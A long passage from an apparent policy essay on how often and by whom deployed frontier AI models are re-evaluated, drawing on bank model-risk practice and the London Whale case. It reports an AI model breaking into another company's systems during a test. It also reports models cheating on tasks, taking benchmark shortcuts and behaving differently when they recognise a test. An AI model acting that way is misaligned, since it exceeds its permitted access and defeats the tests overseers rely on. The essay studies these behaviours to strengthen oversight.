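A provider that has found no harmful changes can't safely assume that the rate is low. By the rule of three, 12 months without a harmful change are still consistent with a rate of up to 3/12, or 0.25 a month. At that rate, the best interval in the example is about 13 days. After three years without a harmful change, the same calculation gives about 23 days. These figures also assume that the tests would have found any harmful change, which a provider that has never found one has particular reason to doubt.

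Estimates of h can fail in the same way. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring was not running on the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A provider can reserve its best checks for the most dangerous models only if it knows which models those are. It should therefore start a new model on a frequent schedule and relax the schedule as evidence accumulates.

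Not all harm starts suddenly, either. When a product slowly attracts more vulnerable users, the harm may be small at first and grow each month. If it grows by g dollars a month every month, the average cost of late discovery is rgT²/6 instead of rhT/2, and the best interval becomes:

T = ∛(3c/(rg))

Suppose such a shift begins once every 10 months on average, the monthly harm grows by $100,000 each month, and the test still costs $50,000. The best interval is then ∛15 months, or about 2.5 months. A provider could reasonably test for gradual changes in use once a quarter while checking for sudden faults much more often.

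### Harm to outsiders

The formula gives the best interval for society only if h includes everyone's losses. A company that minimises its own costs will count lost customers and lawsuits, but perhaps not the harm to a stranger attacked with the model's help.

If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, it will act as though h were $200,000 instead of $2 million. Its best interval will be a month instead of 10 days, and the total cost to everyone will be $550,000 a month instead of $316,000. If it bears a hundredth, it will wait more than three months. In general, a company that bears a share s of the harm will prefer an interval 1/√s times as long as if it bore all of it.

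This is the best argument for letting someone other than the provider set the longest permitted interval. It applies even to careful companies, since a company that estimated its own costs perfectly would still test too rarely. It also partly answers the objection that fixed dates are not based on risk, because a provider's own assessment may accurately measure the risk to the provider but leave out much of the risk to other people.

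### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula also assumes that the harm stops once a test finds the fault. This is roughly true of bad programming advice, but not if the model has helped someone make a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model would not take back the information it gave.

An average can partly account for such events. If a dangerous change has a 1% chance each month of leading to a $1 billion disaster, its expected harm is $10 million a month, and the best interval in the example falls to about 4 days. But this calculation treats a small chance of mass death as an ordinary expense, and its result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

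A safety margin is a better basis for setting the interval for such risks. Google DeepMind's framework has "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level and before the next assessment is due. The interval depends on how fast the model's abilities may grow. If a score can rise by at most g points a month and evaluations are T months apart, the warning level should be at least g × T points below the dangerous one.

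Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80%, and better prompts and tools could raise its score by up to 3 points a month. A company that tested the model every six months would need to act once the score reached 62%, while one that tested it every month could wait until 77%. A model that scored 70% today would need another test within about three months, even if nobody changed its weights.

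Google DeepMind allows for this by saying it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress is faster than expected. Anthropic's old rule similarly required a forecast for the period until the next assessment. Both approaches still need an estimate of g, and a sudden discovery could exceed it. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider should test before release and again as soon as a much better method of using the model appears, with scheduled tests as a backup.

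### A layered schedule

No single interval suits every test, because tests differ in cost and find different faults. It makes more sense to test in several layers, running cheap tests often and using expensive ones to find the faults that the cheap ones miss. The formula can give a rough interval for each layer.

Suppose again that harmful changes arrive at a rate of 0.5 a month and that triggered tests catch 80% of them, leaving 0.1 a month. Automated checks catch 80% of the types that remain, and broader tests catch 80% of the rest. The costs and catch rates are invented.

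| Layer | Cost of each test | Harmful changes left to find, per month | Harm per month of delay | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | $1,000 | 0.1 | $2 million | 3 days |
| Broader test | $50,000 | 0.02 | $2 million | 47 days |
| Expert study | $1 million | 0.004 | $2 million | 16 months |
| Expert study, if what remains is more dangerous | $1 million | 0.004 | $20 million | 5 months |

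The last two rows show why people can disagree so much about expert studies. A study every 16 months is enough if the faults that escape the other layers are of ordinary seriousness, but the interval drops to 5 months if they are ten times as harmful. The second assumption seems safer for frontier models, because automated tests are least able to measure some of the worst risks, such as help with biological weapons.

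Running all three layers at these intervals, with an expert study every 5 months, would cost about $2.9 million a year. The expert studies would account for about $2.4 million of that, so cutting back on automated checks would save very little.

The schedule below combines these calculations, the companies' policies and the evidence about how deployed systems change. No company or regulator has adopted it. It applies to a frontier model with many users, and is in addition to tests after trigger events.

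| How often | What to run | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Monitoring of live use, most intensively for agents that can act outside the provider's own systems | Attacks, dangerous actions and sudden failures |
| Daily | A cheap tracker on each way of reaching the model, including the chat app | Changes that nobody reported |
| Weekly | A regression test and a short set of safety questions, with reasoning on and off | Known faults that have returned |
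| Monthly | A review of who uses the system and for what | Shifts in use |
| Every one to three months | A broad safety test, with some new questions drawn from current use and the best known methods of misuse | Gradual changes in behaviour and new risks |
| Every six to twelve months | Open-ended testing by experts, and specialist studies of the most dangerous abilities | Faults that the fixed tests do not cover |
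| Every six months | A public report on every model still in service, with the date and version of each test | Letting outsiders see how old the evidence is |

The ranges leave room for judgment about risk, but the longest interval in each row should be a firm deadline. A provider might run the broad test monthly on an agent with access to people's bank accounts and quarterly on a model that only summarises documents. It could skip an expert study of chemical weapons for a small, old model that had scored far below the dangerous level, provided the margin was wide enough to last until the next evaluation.

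The provider should shorten the interval when a test finds an unexpected serious fault. For example, if the broad quarterly test finds a fault that the weekly tests missed, it would be sensible to run the broad test monthly until the provider has added suitable questions to the weekly set. The provider should be more cautious about lengthening an interval, because even a year without serious faults is weak evidence that harmful changes are rare.

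A deployer usually needs a much smaller set of scheduled tests. Suppose a company's support chatbot costs $2,000 to test properly, a harmful change gets past its other checks once every 10 months, and each such change costs the company and its customers $20,000 a month until it is found. The formula gives an interval of √(4,000 / 2,000), or about 1.4 months. The deployer could run a few dozen automated questions every week and a fuller test every six weeks. It could leave the tests for dangerous abilities to the provider, unless it had added tools or training that might affect those abilities.

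## Who should do the checking

A company can test its model on schedule and still learn little if the testers want it to pass, don't understand it, or can't get anyone to act on what they find. Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for checking that avoids these problems.

### Effective challenge at a bank

In the FDIC text of the 2011 guidance, effective challenge means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. They need incentives, competence and influence.

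Reviewers have better incentives when they work apart from the developers and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Competence means understanding both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the bank and the support of senior managers. The guidance suggests judging influence partly by results, such as whether validations have led the bank to change its models or how it uses them. If a team has approved 200 models without prompting a single change, either the models were unusually good or the team has no influence.

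Banks divide the work among several groups. For example, developers build and test a car-loan model, and the lending department owns it and answers for its performance. Validators then test it independently, and risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict its use. Internal auditors check that the validations happened on time and that the validators had the right skills and incentives, but they don't test the model again. An auditor who did some of the validation should not help judge the whole arrangement. A bank can hire outsiders for any of this, but someone inside the bank has to be able to understand and evaluate their results.

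The 2011 guidance prefers that validators be separate from developers but doesn't require it. Developers may do some of the validation if an independent person critically reviews their work and runs additional tests. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text goes further by making the quality of validation depend on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It still calls for validators to have enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made, but it drops the earlier advice about pay and the statement that control staff should be able to restrict a model.

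The new wording is defensible because a separate department can still produce shallow reviews, and a small bank may not have enough experts for two teams. But an examiner can easily see whether the validators report to the head of trading, and would find it much harder to judge how rigorous their reviews are.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts somewhat like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The positions were so large that other investors called the trader behind them "the London whale". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how a new risk model helped the positions grow.

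In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, where the trader worked, exceeded its value-at-risk limit. Senior executives raised the limit temporarily, while the office's traders and analysts hurried to get approval for a new model that they expected to give much lower figures. The analyst who built it worked with the traders and had never designed a value-at-risk model before. He told the subcommittee that he had felt rushed and under a lot of pressure from his supervisor, who ran the trading operation.

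The bank's Model Review Group found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them. Nobody set dates for the plans or completed them. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but this time the group did little back-testing and did not compare the two models' results. The bank approved the new model on 30 January, and the office's reported value-at-risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million.

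The bank did not change the office's limit, so the traders could take much more risk without exceeding it. Their derivatives grew from a net $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The new model also depended on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and an overworked employee in London pasted the wrong figures into one of them, according to Fortune (2013). In May the bank went back to the old model.

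Influence failed most clearly, because the reviewers found real faults and the bank used the model anyway, almost ten months after the 2011 guidance came out. Incentives failed too, because the people who wanted a lower risk figure were in charge of building the model. The evidence on competence is mixed. The reviewers knew enough to find the faults, but the subcommittee found no sign that they asked why reported risk had halved. The analyst was surprised when he later learned how far reported risk had fallen.

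The bank's outside supervisor, the OCC, did not help at the time. The bank sent the OCC copies of its emails about the new model, and the OCC asked no questions.

Michael Cavanagh, a member of JPMorgan's operating committee, led the bank's own investigation. A critic told Fortune that a company chooses this kind of review when it doesn't want to find anything too damaging, and the magazine noted that much of the blame fell on junior staff and on executives who had already left. Senate investigators repeatedly drew on the bank's findings, so the internal review was useful evidence, but it shouldn't have been the only review.

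### Who can challenge an AI company

Four groups test frontier models, and none of them has everything that effective challenge requires.

| Who tests | Access | Time | Right to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Potentially everything, including weights and logs | Continuous, but with launch dates to meet | Usually needs the company's approval | Depends on the executives |
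| Outside evaluators, whom companies sometimes pay | Usually the API, sometimes with internal documents | Often one to three weeks before release | Depends on a contract that is rarely public | None |
| Government institutes in the US and UK | Early versions, by agreement with the company | Often about a week before release | Depends on the agreement | None under voluntary agreements |
| Academic testers | The public API or app | As long as the version remains available | Free, unless the provider's terms restrict testing | None, except through publicity |

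Internal teams know the most, but they can fail to influence decisions, as happened at JPMorgan. Similarly, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its scaling policy, make the final decision on its risk reports. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under that officer. These measures make it harder to hide a bad result, but they don't let the safety team hold back a model.

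Outside evaluators often have very little time to test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have made public. It gives only a rough picture, because an AI model did the research with spot checks by a person, and the list omits tests of unknown length. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

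Another evaluator, Apollo Research, received Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo had the competence, and its decision not to give a hurried verdict suggests that its incentives were sound, but it had no influence over the release date.

Time pressure should be much lower after release, when there is no launch to delay. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessments are usually done once, and that companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to retest them.

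Academics have done some of the best-documented testing of released models. Kirgis and colleagues had the time and freedom to measure and publish the change in a ChatGPT model between August and October 2025, but no access to the records that would have shown its cause. Companies can sometimes provide that access, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 when it let three outside groups study how people use Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's systems. A rival has the skills and a good reason to find faults, though two rivals that test each other regularly may become less critical of each other.

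### Four levels of assurance

Outside testers can report "we found no serious problems" after a week of testing or after a year. To distinguish between such reports, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
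|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions through the API, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; training and test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
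| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and any process or decision they ask about | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with secure hardware records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. Sabotage here means that a model might secretly undermine the work people give it.

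Level 2 matters most for deployed models, because it is the first level where auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers receive. They also rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Auditors at level 1 mostly have to trust the company on both points, so their findings can go out of date with the next update.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and each conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, an auditor might find that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks, assuming it has no tool for running code. If the company added such a tool in March, the finding would lapse then, even if the next audit was not due until June. This is a good way to combine outside audits with trigger events, but the company would have to report such changes to the auditor as they happen.

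Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI models and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to be careful with its cost estimates, but its list of what each level can miss is unusually frank.

### Anthropic's reviewers and the White House's auditors

Anthropic's policy has some of the most detailed rules for outside reviewers that any AI company has published. It requires an outside review of a risk report only if both of these conditions hold:

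- The report covers a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI that has helped to double the pace of progress.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, can also demand a review at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic says it is working towards outside review, and calls its approach an experiment.

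The rules on incentives bar the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. A reviewer's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

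The rules on reviewers' influence are much weaker. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report but doesn't promise this. Reviewers comment on Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, but the rules don't entitle them to test the model themselves.

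METR reviewed the sabotage report before these rules were introduced in February 2026. It is not clear that any risk report has yet met both conditions for a required review.

The White House has taken a broader but vaguer approach. On 3 December 2026 it published dates for commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

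| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team; appoint an outside auditor; publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards; try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish. Companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards take effect, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. None of the five commitments gives an auditor the right to publish findings or delay a release. A company could meet every deadline with an audit at or below the lowest assurance level. The board committee could be the most useful part, because it would let auditors report to someone above the executives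 who want to launch.

### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outsiders who test a model without an agreement with its provider may be breaking the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found terms that may prohibit this at six of the nine providers they studied. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their models for competing products, in language broad enough that it might also cover benchmarking.

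A university that measures how often a chatbot encourages delusions isn't building a competing product, but its lawyers may still advise against relying on that distinction. In July 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that providers do enforce these clauses, but not that they would use them against academics, since OpenAI is a direct competitor.

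Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Brundage and colleagues also support a safe harbour if testers follow established good practice, and want it drafted to avoid gaps in liability for harm.

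Two of the suggested conditions could cause problems. A ban on testing for commercial purposes could exclude paid auditors, and deployers who test a model before building a product on it. If testers had to notify the provider beforehand, a dishonest provider could give the testers' accounts a better model than it gives everyone else. Requiring notice after the test but before publication would be safer, and would still give the provider time to correct errors and fix anything dangerous.

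A safe harbour would also need to protect testers from both lawsuits and account closures, because the easiest way for a provider to stop a test is to close the tester's account.

### Objections to outside checks

Companies have legitimate secrets, including their training methods and the details of their safety filters. But Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and specialists they hire to break into their systems. Auditors can go to the company's premises to read the most sensitive documents, then give the board a full report and publish a shortened one. Much post-release testing doesn't require access to secrets, because testers only have to ask the public system questions.

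Security is a more serious worry, because every outsider with access to a model's weights is another possible target for thieves, who have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. A malicious user with access to a version without safety filters would be dangerous even without the weights. These risks are a strong reason to keep the deepest access rare and on-site. They barely apply to tests through the ordinary API with the usual filters on, because the public already uses the system that way.

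There may also be too few qualified people. Suppose the six companies in the White House agreement each had a second-level audit twice a year, and each audit took three months. That would be 36 months of work a year, enough to keep three teams busy. Each team would need specialists in biology, computer security and model behaviour, and the AI companies want to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor subcontract specialist work. They also warn against growing so fast that audits turn into box-ticking. The FDIC text adds that outsiders need time to learn how the company's systems work.

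Outside approval can delay repairs, as Europe's experience with bank models shows. After release, though, outsiders can usually test a system while people continue to use it, and only a bad result has to interrupt that use. Delay is therefore mainly a problem when a launch or a fix needs approval first, and a provider can shorten it by giving evaluators early versions.

The hardest problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor's findings can look for another. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts, and observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. From the third level upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also want a body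 modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies, which would oversee AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Disclosure would help, but it leaves the auditor dependent on the client. It would probably be better for all the companies to pay into a common fund and for the oversight body to assign the auditors. A company could then complain about its auditor, but it couldn't choose a friendlier one. Until such a body exists, a rule like Anthropic's, against reviewers whose income comes entirely from AI companies, is a sensible minimum.

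### Which checks need outsiders

Outsiders cannot run every test on a system that changes every week. They should run a test themselves when the company has a lot to gain from a good result, or when a mistake could badly hurt people who never chose to use the product. For most other checks, the company can run the tests and an outsider can review its work. No regulator or company has adopted the division of work below.

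| Check | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Whether the live system is the one the company tested | Outsiders every time |
| Tests of the most dangerous abilities, before a major release and in each later expert study | Outsiders every time, alongside the company's own team |
| The cause of a serious incident | Outsiders every time, with access to the company's findings |
| A new test, grader or threshold that makes a model look much safer | Outsiders every time, comparing the old and new methods |
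| The broad safety test every one to three months | The company; outsiders rerun part of it and add secret questions |
| Weekly tests, prompt edits, filter changes and routine engineering | The company; outsiders rerun a random sample and review the records |
| Monitoring of live use | The company, for privacy; outsiders check its methods and error rates |

An outsider can do the first check by running a tracker, which costs a few dollars a year, and investigating when it raises an alarm. To confirm that the deployed system matches the tested one, the outsider also needs reference answers from the version described in the safety report.

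The fourth check comes from the London Whale case. The Senate subcommittee recommended investigating models that substantially lower reported risk. An AI company could replace a strict grader with a lenient one and see its measured rate of harmful answers fall by half, even though the model had not changed. Running both graders on the same stored answers would show in an afternoon that the new grader caused the drop.

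Random sampling lets a few outsiders supervise a lot of internal testing. Suppose a company runs a safety test every week and misreports the results in five weeks of the year. If an outsider picks 10 weeks at random and reruns the test in each, the chance of picking at least one of the five bad weeks is:

1 − C(42, 5) / C(52, 5) ≈ 67%

Here C(52, 5) is the number of ways to place the five bad weeks in the year, and C(42, 5) is the number that avoid all 10 of the chosen weeks. If the outsider checks 20 weeks, the chance of catching at least one bad week rises to 92%. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single misreported week, which would escape a 10-week sample about four times in five. The outsider should rerun the test within the same week, before the system changes, and the company should submit its own result before it learns which weeks the outsider has picked.

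Deployers can use a simpler form of independent checking. A company with a small support chatbot doesn't need an outside auditor, but someone who did not write the prompt should choose some of the test questions and read the failures. That person also needs the authority to switch the chatbot off.

Outside testers of frontier models also need some influence, though not necessarily a veto over every release. A provider could promise that if a model failed an outside test, it would admit no new users and add no new tools until it had fixed the fault and the same tester had retested the model. JPMorgan's reviewers had no such rule when they asked for repairs that the bank never made.

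## Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Regulators designed back-testing, materiality ratings and effective challenge for models that estimate numbers, such as default rates and trading losses. Frontier models differ from these in at least seven ways. Some only make testing harder, while others remove a protection that bank supervisors assume is in place.

### No stated purpose

A bank's validators can check a model against a statement of its purpose, such as predicting defaults on car loans. Nobody can write such a statement for a frontier model, because people use the same model to draft wedding speeches, repair software and ask about chest pain. A chatbot also doesn't fit the FDIC's definition of a model, which covers only methods with quantitative outputs, although the agency wanted rigorous controls on more qualitative methods too.

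When a model has no set purpose, its safety score depends on which questions the testers chose. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. A different set might rank the two models in the opposite order.

But each use of a model can have a purpose, even if the model itself has none. The Federal Reserve points out that similar models can carry different risks at two banks. A hospital group that builds a triage assistant knows what the assistant is for and can validate it much as a bank would. A model provider can't do this for every product built on its model, but it can list the main uses and give each one tests and a review date, as a bank does with the entries in its inventory. It can also list things the model must never do and test for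 them regardless of use. Neither list will be complete, so the provider has to keep adding uses it finds through monitoring. It should then say that it has validated the listed uses, not that the model is safe.

### Harms that nobody records

A bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, but an AI provider sees only the conversation and rarely learns what happened next. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice may never link any harm to that advice, and someone who gets help with a weapon will hide it.

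The worst harms are also too rare for us to estimate their frequency by counting them, and even a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Banks have this problem too. Under the Basel rules, banks that use their own credit models must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand, and no bank has a thousand years of data. So banks also run stress tests, which estimate what would happen in a deep recession, for example, and watch for early warnings such as missed first payments.

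AI companies can use the same tools. They can run a kind of stress test by having experts attack a model with its safeguards switched off, and they can treat near misses as early warnings. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

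A bank can also calibrate its early warnings, because after a few years it knows what share of borrowers who miss their first payment go on to default. Nobody knows what share of AI near misses would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a provider's agents carry out a million tasks a day and take a seriously unauthorised action in one of every 10,000. That is 100 such actions a day, so the provider can measure the rate accurately within a week. If one in a million of these actions led to a catastrophe, there would be one about every 27 years. But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of 100, the average wait could be as short as 100 days or as long as 2,700 years.

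A provider can therefore learn from near misses that the risk has risen, but not how high it is. That is enough to trigger a re-evaluation. For ordinary harms, providers could check outcomes more, as banks do, by asking a sample of willing users a week later whether the model's code ran or whether a doctor agreed with its advice.

### Models that recognise a test

A credit-scoring formula gives an invented applicant the same score as a real one with the same details, but a frontier model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

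Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and ability tests and others from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each came from. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Models that can recognise tests when asked may not do so in ordinary work.

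A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly separate tests from real prompts by reading the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. This appears to be Apollo's decision about Opus 4.6, which would mean lack of time was not the only reason.

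The evidence on whether models then behave differently is mixed. Some of the measured effects are small:

- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap in compliance of more than 1 percent. It also cites work from 2026 in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.
- *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently in open models, though it examines the change in behaviour closely in just one.
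- Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes an experiment that found a larger effect. Anthropic suppressed activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with suspicious or fake content. The model then less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more.

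The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, working as agents, handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for instance, might work around a barrier it would otherwise respect.

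The effect matters for re-evaluation because it can differ between versions of a model, and then it does not cancel out when a tester compares them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave two successive Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The table shows how often each model cheated.

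| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A tester who included the line would measure an improvement of 46 percentage points between the two models, twice the 23 points measured without it. Even 23 points may overstate the improvement, since Fable 5.2 could have recognised the trap without being told. Fable 5.2 did take shortcuts on an ordinary programming benchmark with an exploitable flaw. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they show how a safety score could improve faster than the model's behaviour in real use.

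*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports similar evidence from Anthropic's own audit. The company scored 43% of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model, as showing test awareness connected to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema finds the wording of Anthropic's report confusing and objects that the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

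Fixed tests are still useful, but in each re-evaluation of a frontier model, the tester should also run part of the test in a form that looks like ordinary use and compare the results with what monitoring finds in live traffic. Bank validators can skip this step. OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two. If a new version improves only on questions that are obviously tests, the provider should not count the improvement.

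### Who pays for the mistakes

A bank that relies on a bad model usually loses its own money. According to the FDIC text, the bank ultimately bears model risk, which the Federal Reserve now defines as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank can hold extra capital against such losses, and the Basel back-testing rule automatically raises its capital requirement if a trading model fails badly.

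When a chatbot encourages a delusion or an agent breaks into another company's systems, most of the harm falls on people outside the company that made it. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to that company, but no more than the company is worth. A company worth $50 billion would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $500 billion disaster. Under the earlier formula, it would choose to test about a third as often as it should.

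Banks also impose losses on others, as they did on taxpayers in 2008. Governments require banks to hold capital partly for this reason, so the comparison with AI companies is closer than it first looks. A regulator could require AI companies to carry insurance or contribute to a compensation fund. Either would suit harms that money can repair, such as lost data or a fraudulent payment.

Money can't make up for harms like an epidemic, so the closest thing to a capital cushion is a limit on what the model may do, such as fewer tools or a smaller group of users, until the provider has better evidence. The FDIC text warns that a bank may come to treat a cushion as a substitute for improving the model. A provider could make the same mistake by adding more filters around a model it ought to retrain.

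### Examiners with standing access

US bank examiners can review a bank's models during routine examinations. AI companies face nothing quite like this, but the European Commission came closer on 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. It can demand documents, test a model through its API or examine the source code, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

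These penalties are much tougher than anything in the new US guidance on bank models, which sets no enforceable standards. But the Commission has more limited access than a bank examiner, and its role is closer to an investigator's. It may test a model to check compliance if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists.

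The European Commission may also lack staff. The experts who led the drafting of its code expected the strictest rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. That would still be only about 7 to 20 people per company.

Standing access doesn't ensure that a supervisor pays attention. In 2012, the OCC received JPMorgan's emails about its new risk model and asked no questions. The Commission could get much of the benefit of standing access without a permanent presence. For example, it could ask for the evidence behind two or three claims in each company's six-monthly report, and test the model itself if the evidence was weak.

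### Buying a model that the buyer can't inspect

Deployers of frontier models are in much the same position as a bank that must validate a purchased model without seeing its code. *Responsible Innovation* (2025), a framework for using language models in finance, acknowledges that banks' usual methods often work poorly here because buyers see little of how the models work or what data went into them.

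Most of the FDIC's advice on vendors still applies, because it does not depend on seeing inside the model. A deployer can vary the inputs, compare the answers with those of another model, and keep records of what happened to its own customers. The FDIC also expects vendors to monitor their products and disclose the results to customers, and deployers could ask AI providers to promise this in their contracts. A small deployer does not need its own AI researchers. Under the 2011 guidance, a simple bank could manage without a modelling team if it chose models that suited its size and business.

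Varying the inputs reveals much less about a chatbot than about a credit model. If a bank tries five values for each of ten inputs to a credit model, there are about 9.8 million combinations, and a computer can run them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than any test could cover. Two questions that mean the same thing to a person can also get different answers.

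Deployers can reduce this problem by narrowing the product. An assistant that sorts each message into one of 12 categories and sends a human-written reply can fail in far fewer ways than one that writes its own. A deployer that needs free conversation has to accept that its validation covers only a sample, and rely more on monitoring.

### One fault in a thousand firms

Bank validation works one firm at a time, while a frontier model may serve thousands of firms at once. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods, but only for models within a single bank.

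Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, about ten firms have one in a typical month. If all the firms use the same model, the monthly average is still ten, but no firm has a fault in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 have one in the other month. A firm that validates only its own product will find the same 1% risk in both cases. It may not discover that other firms share its fault until it needs help from one of them.

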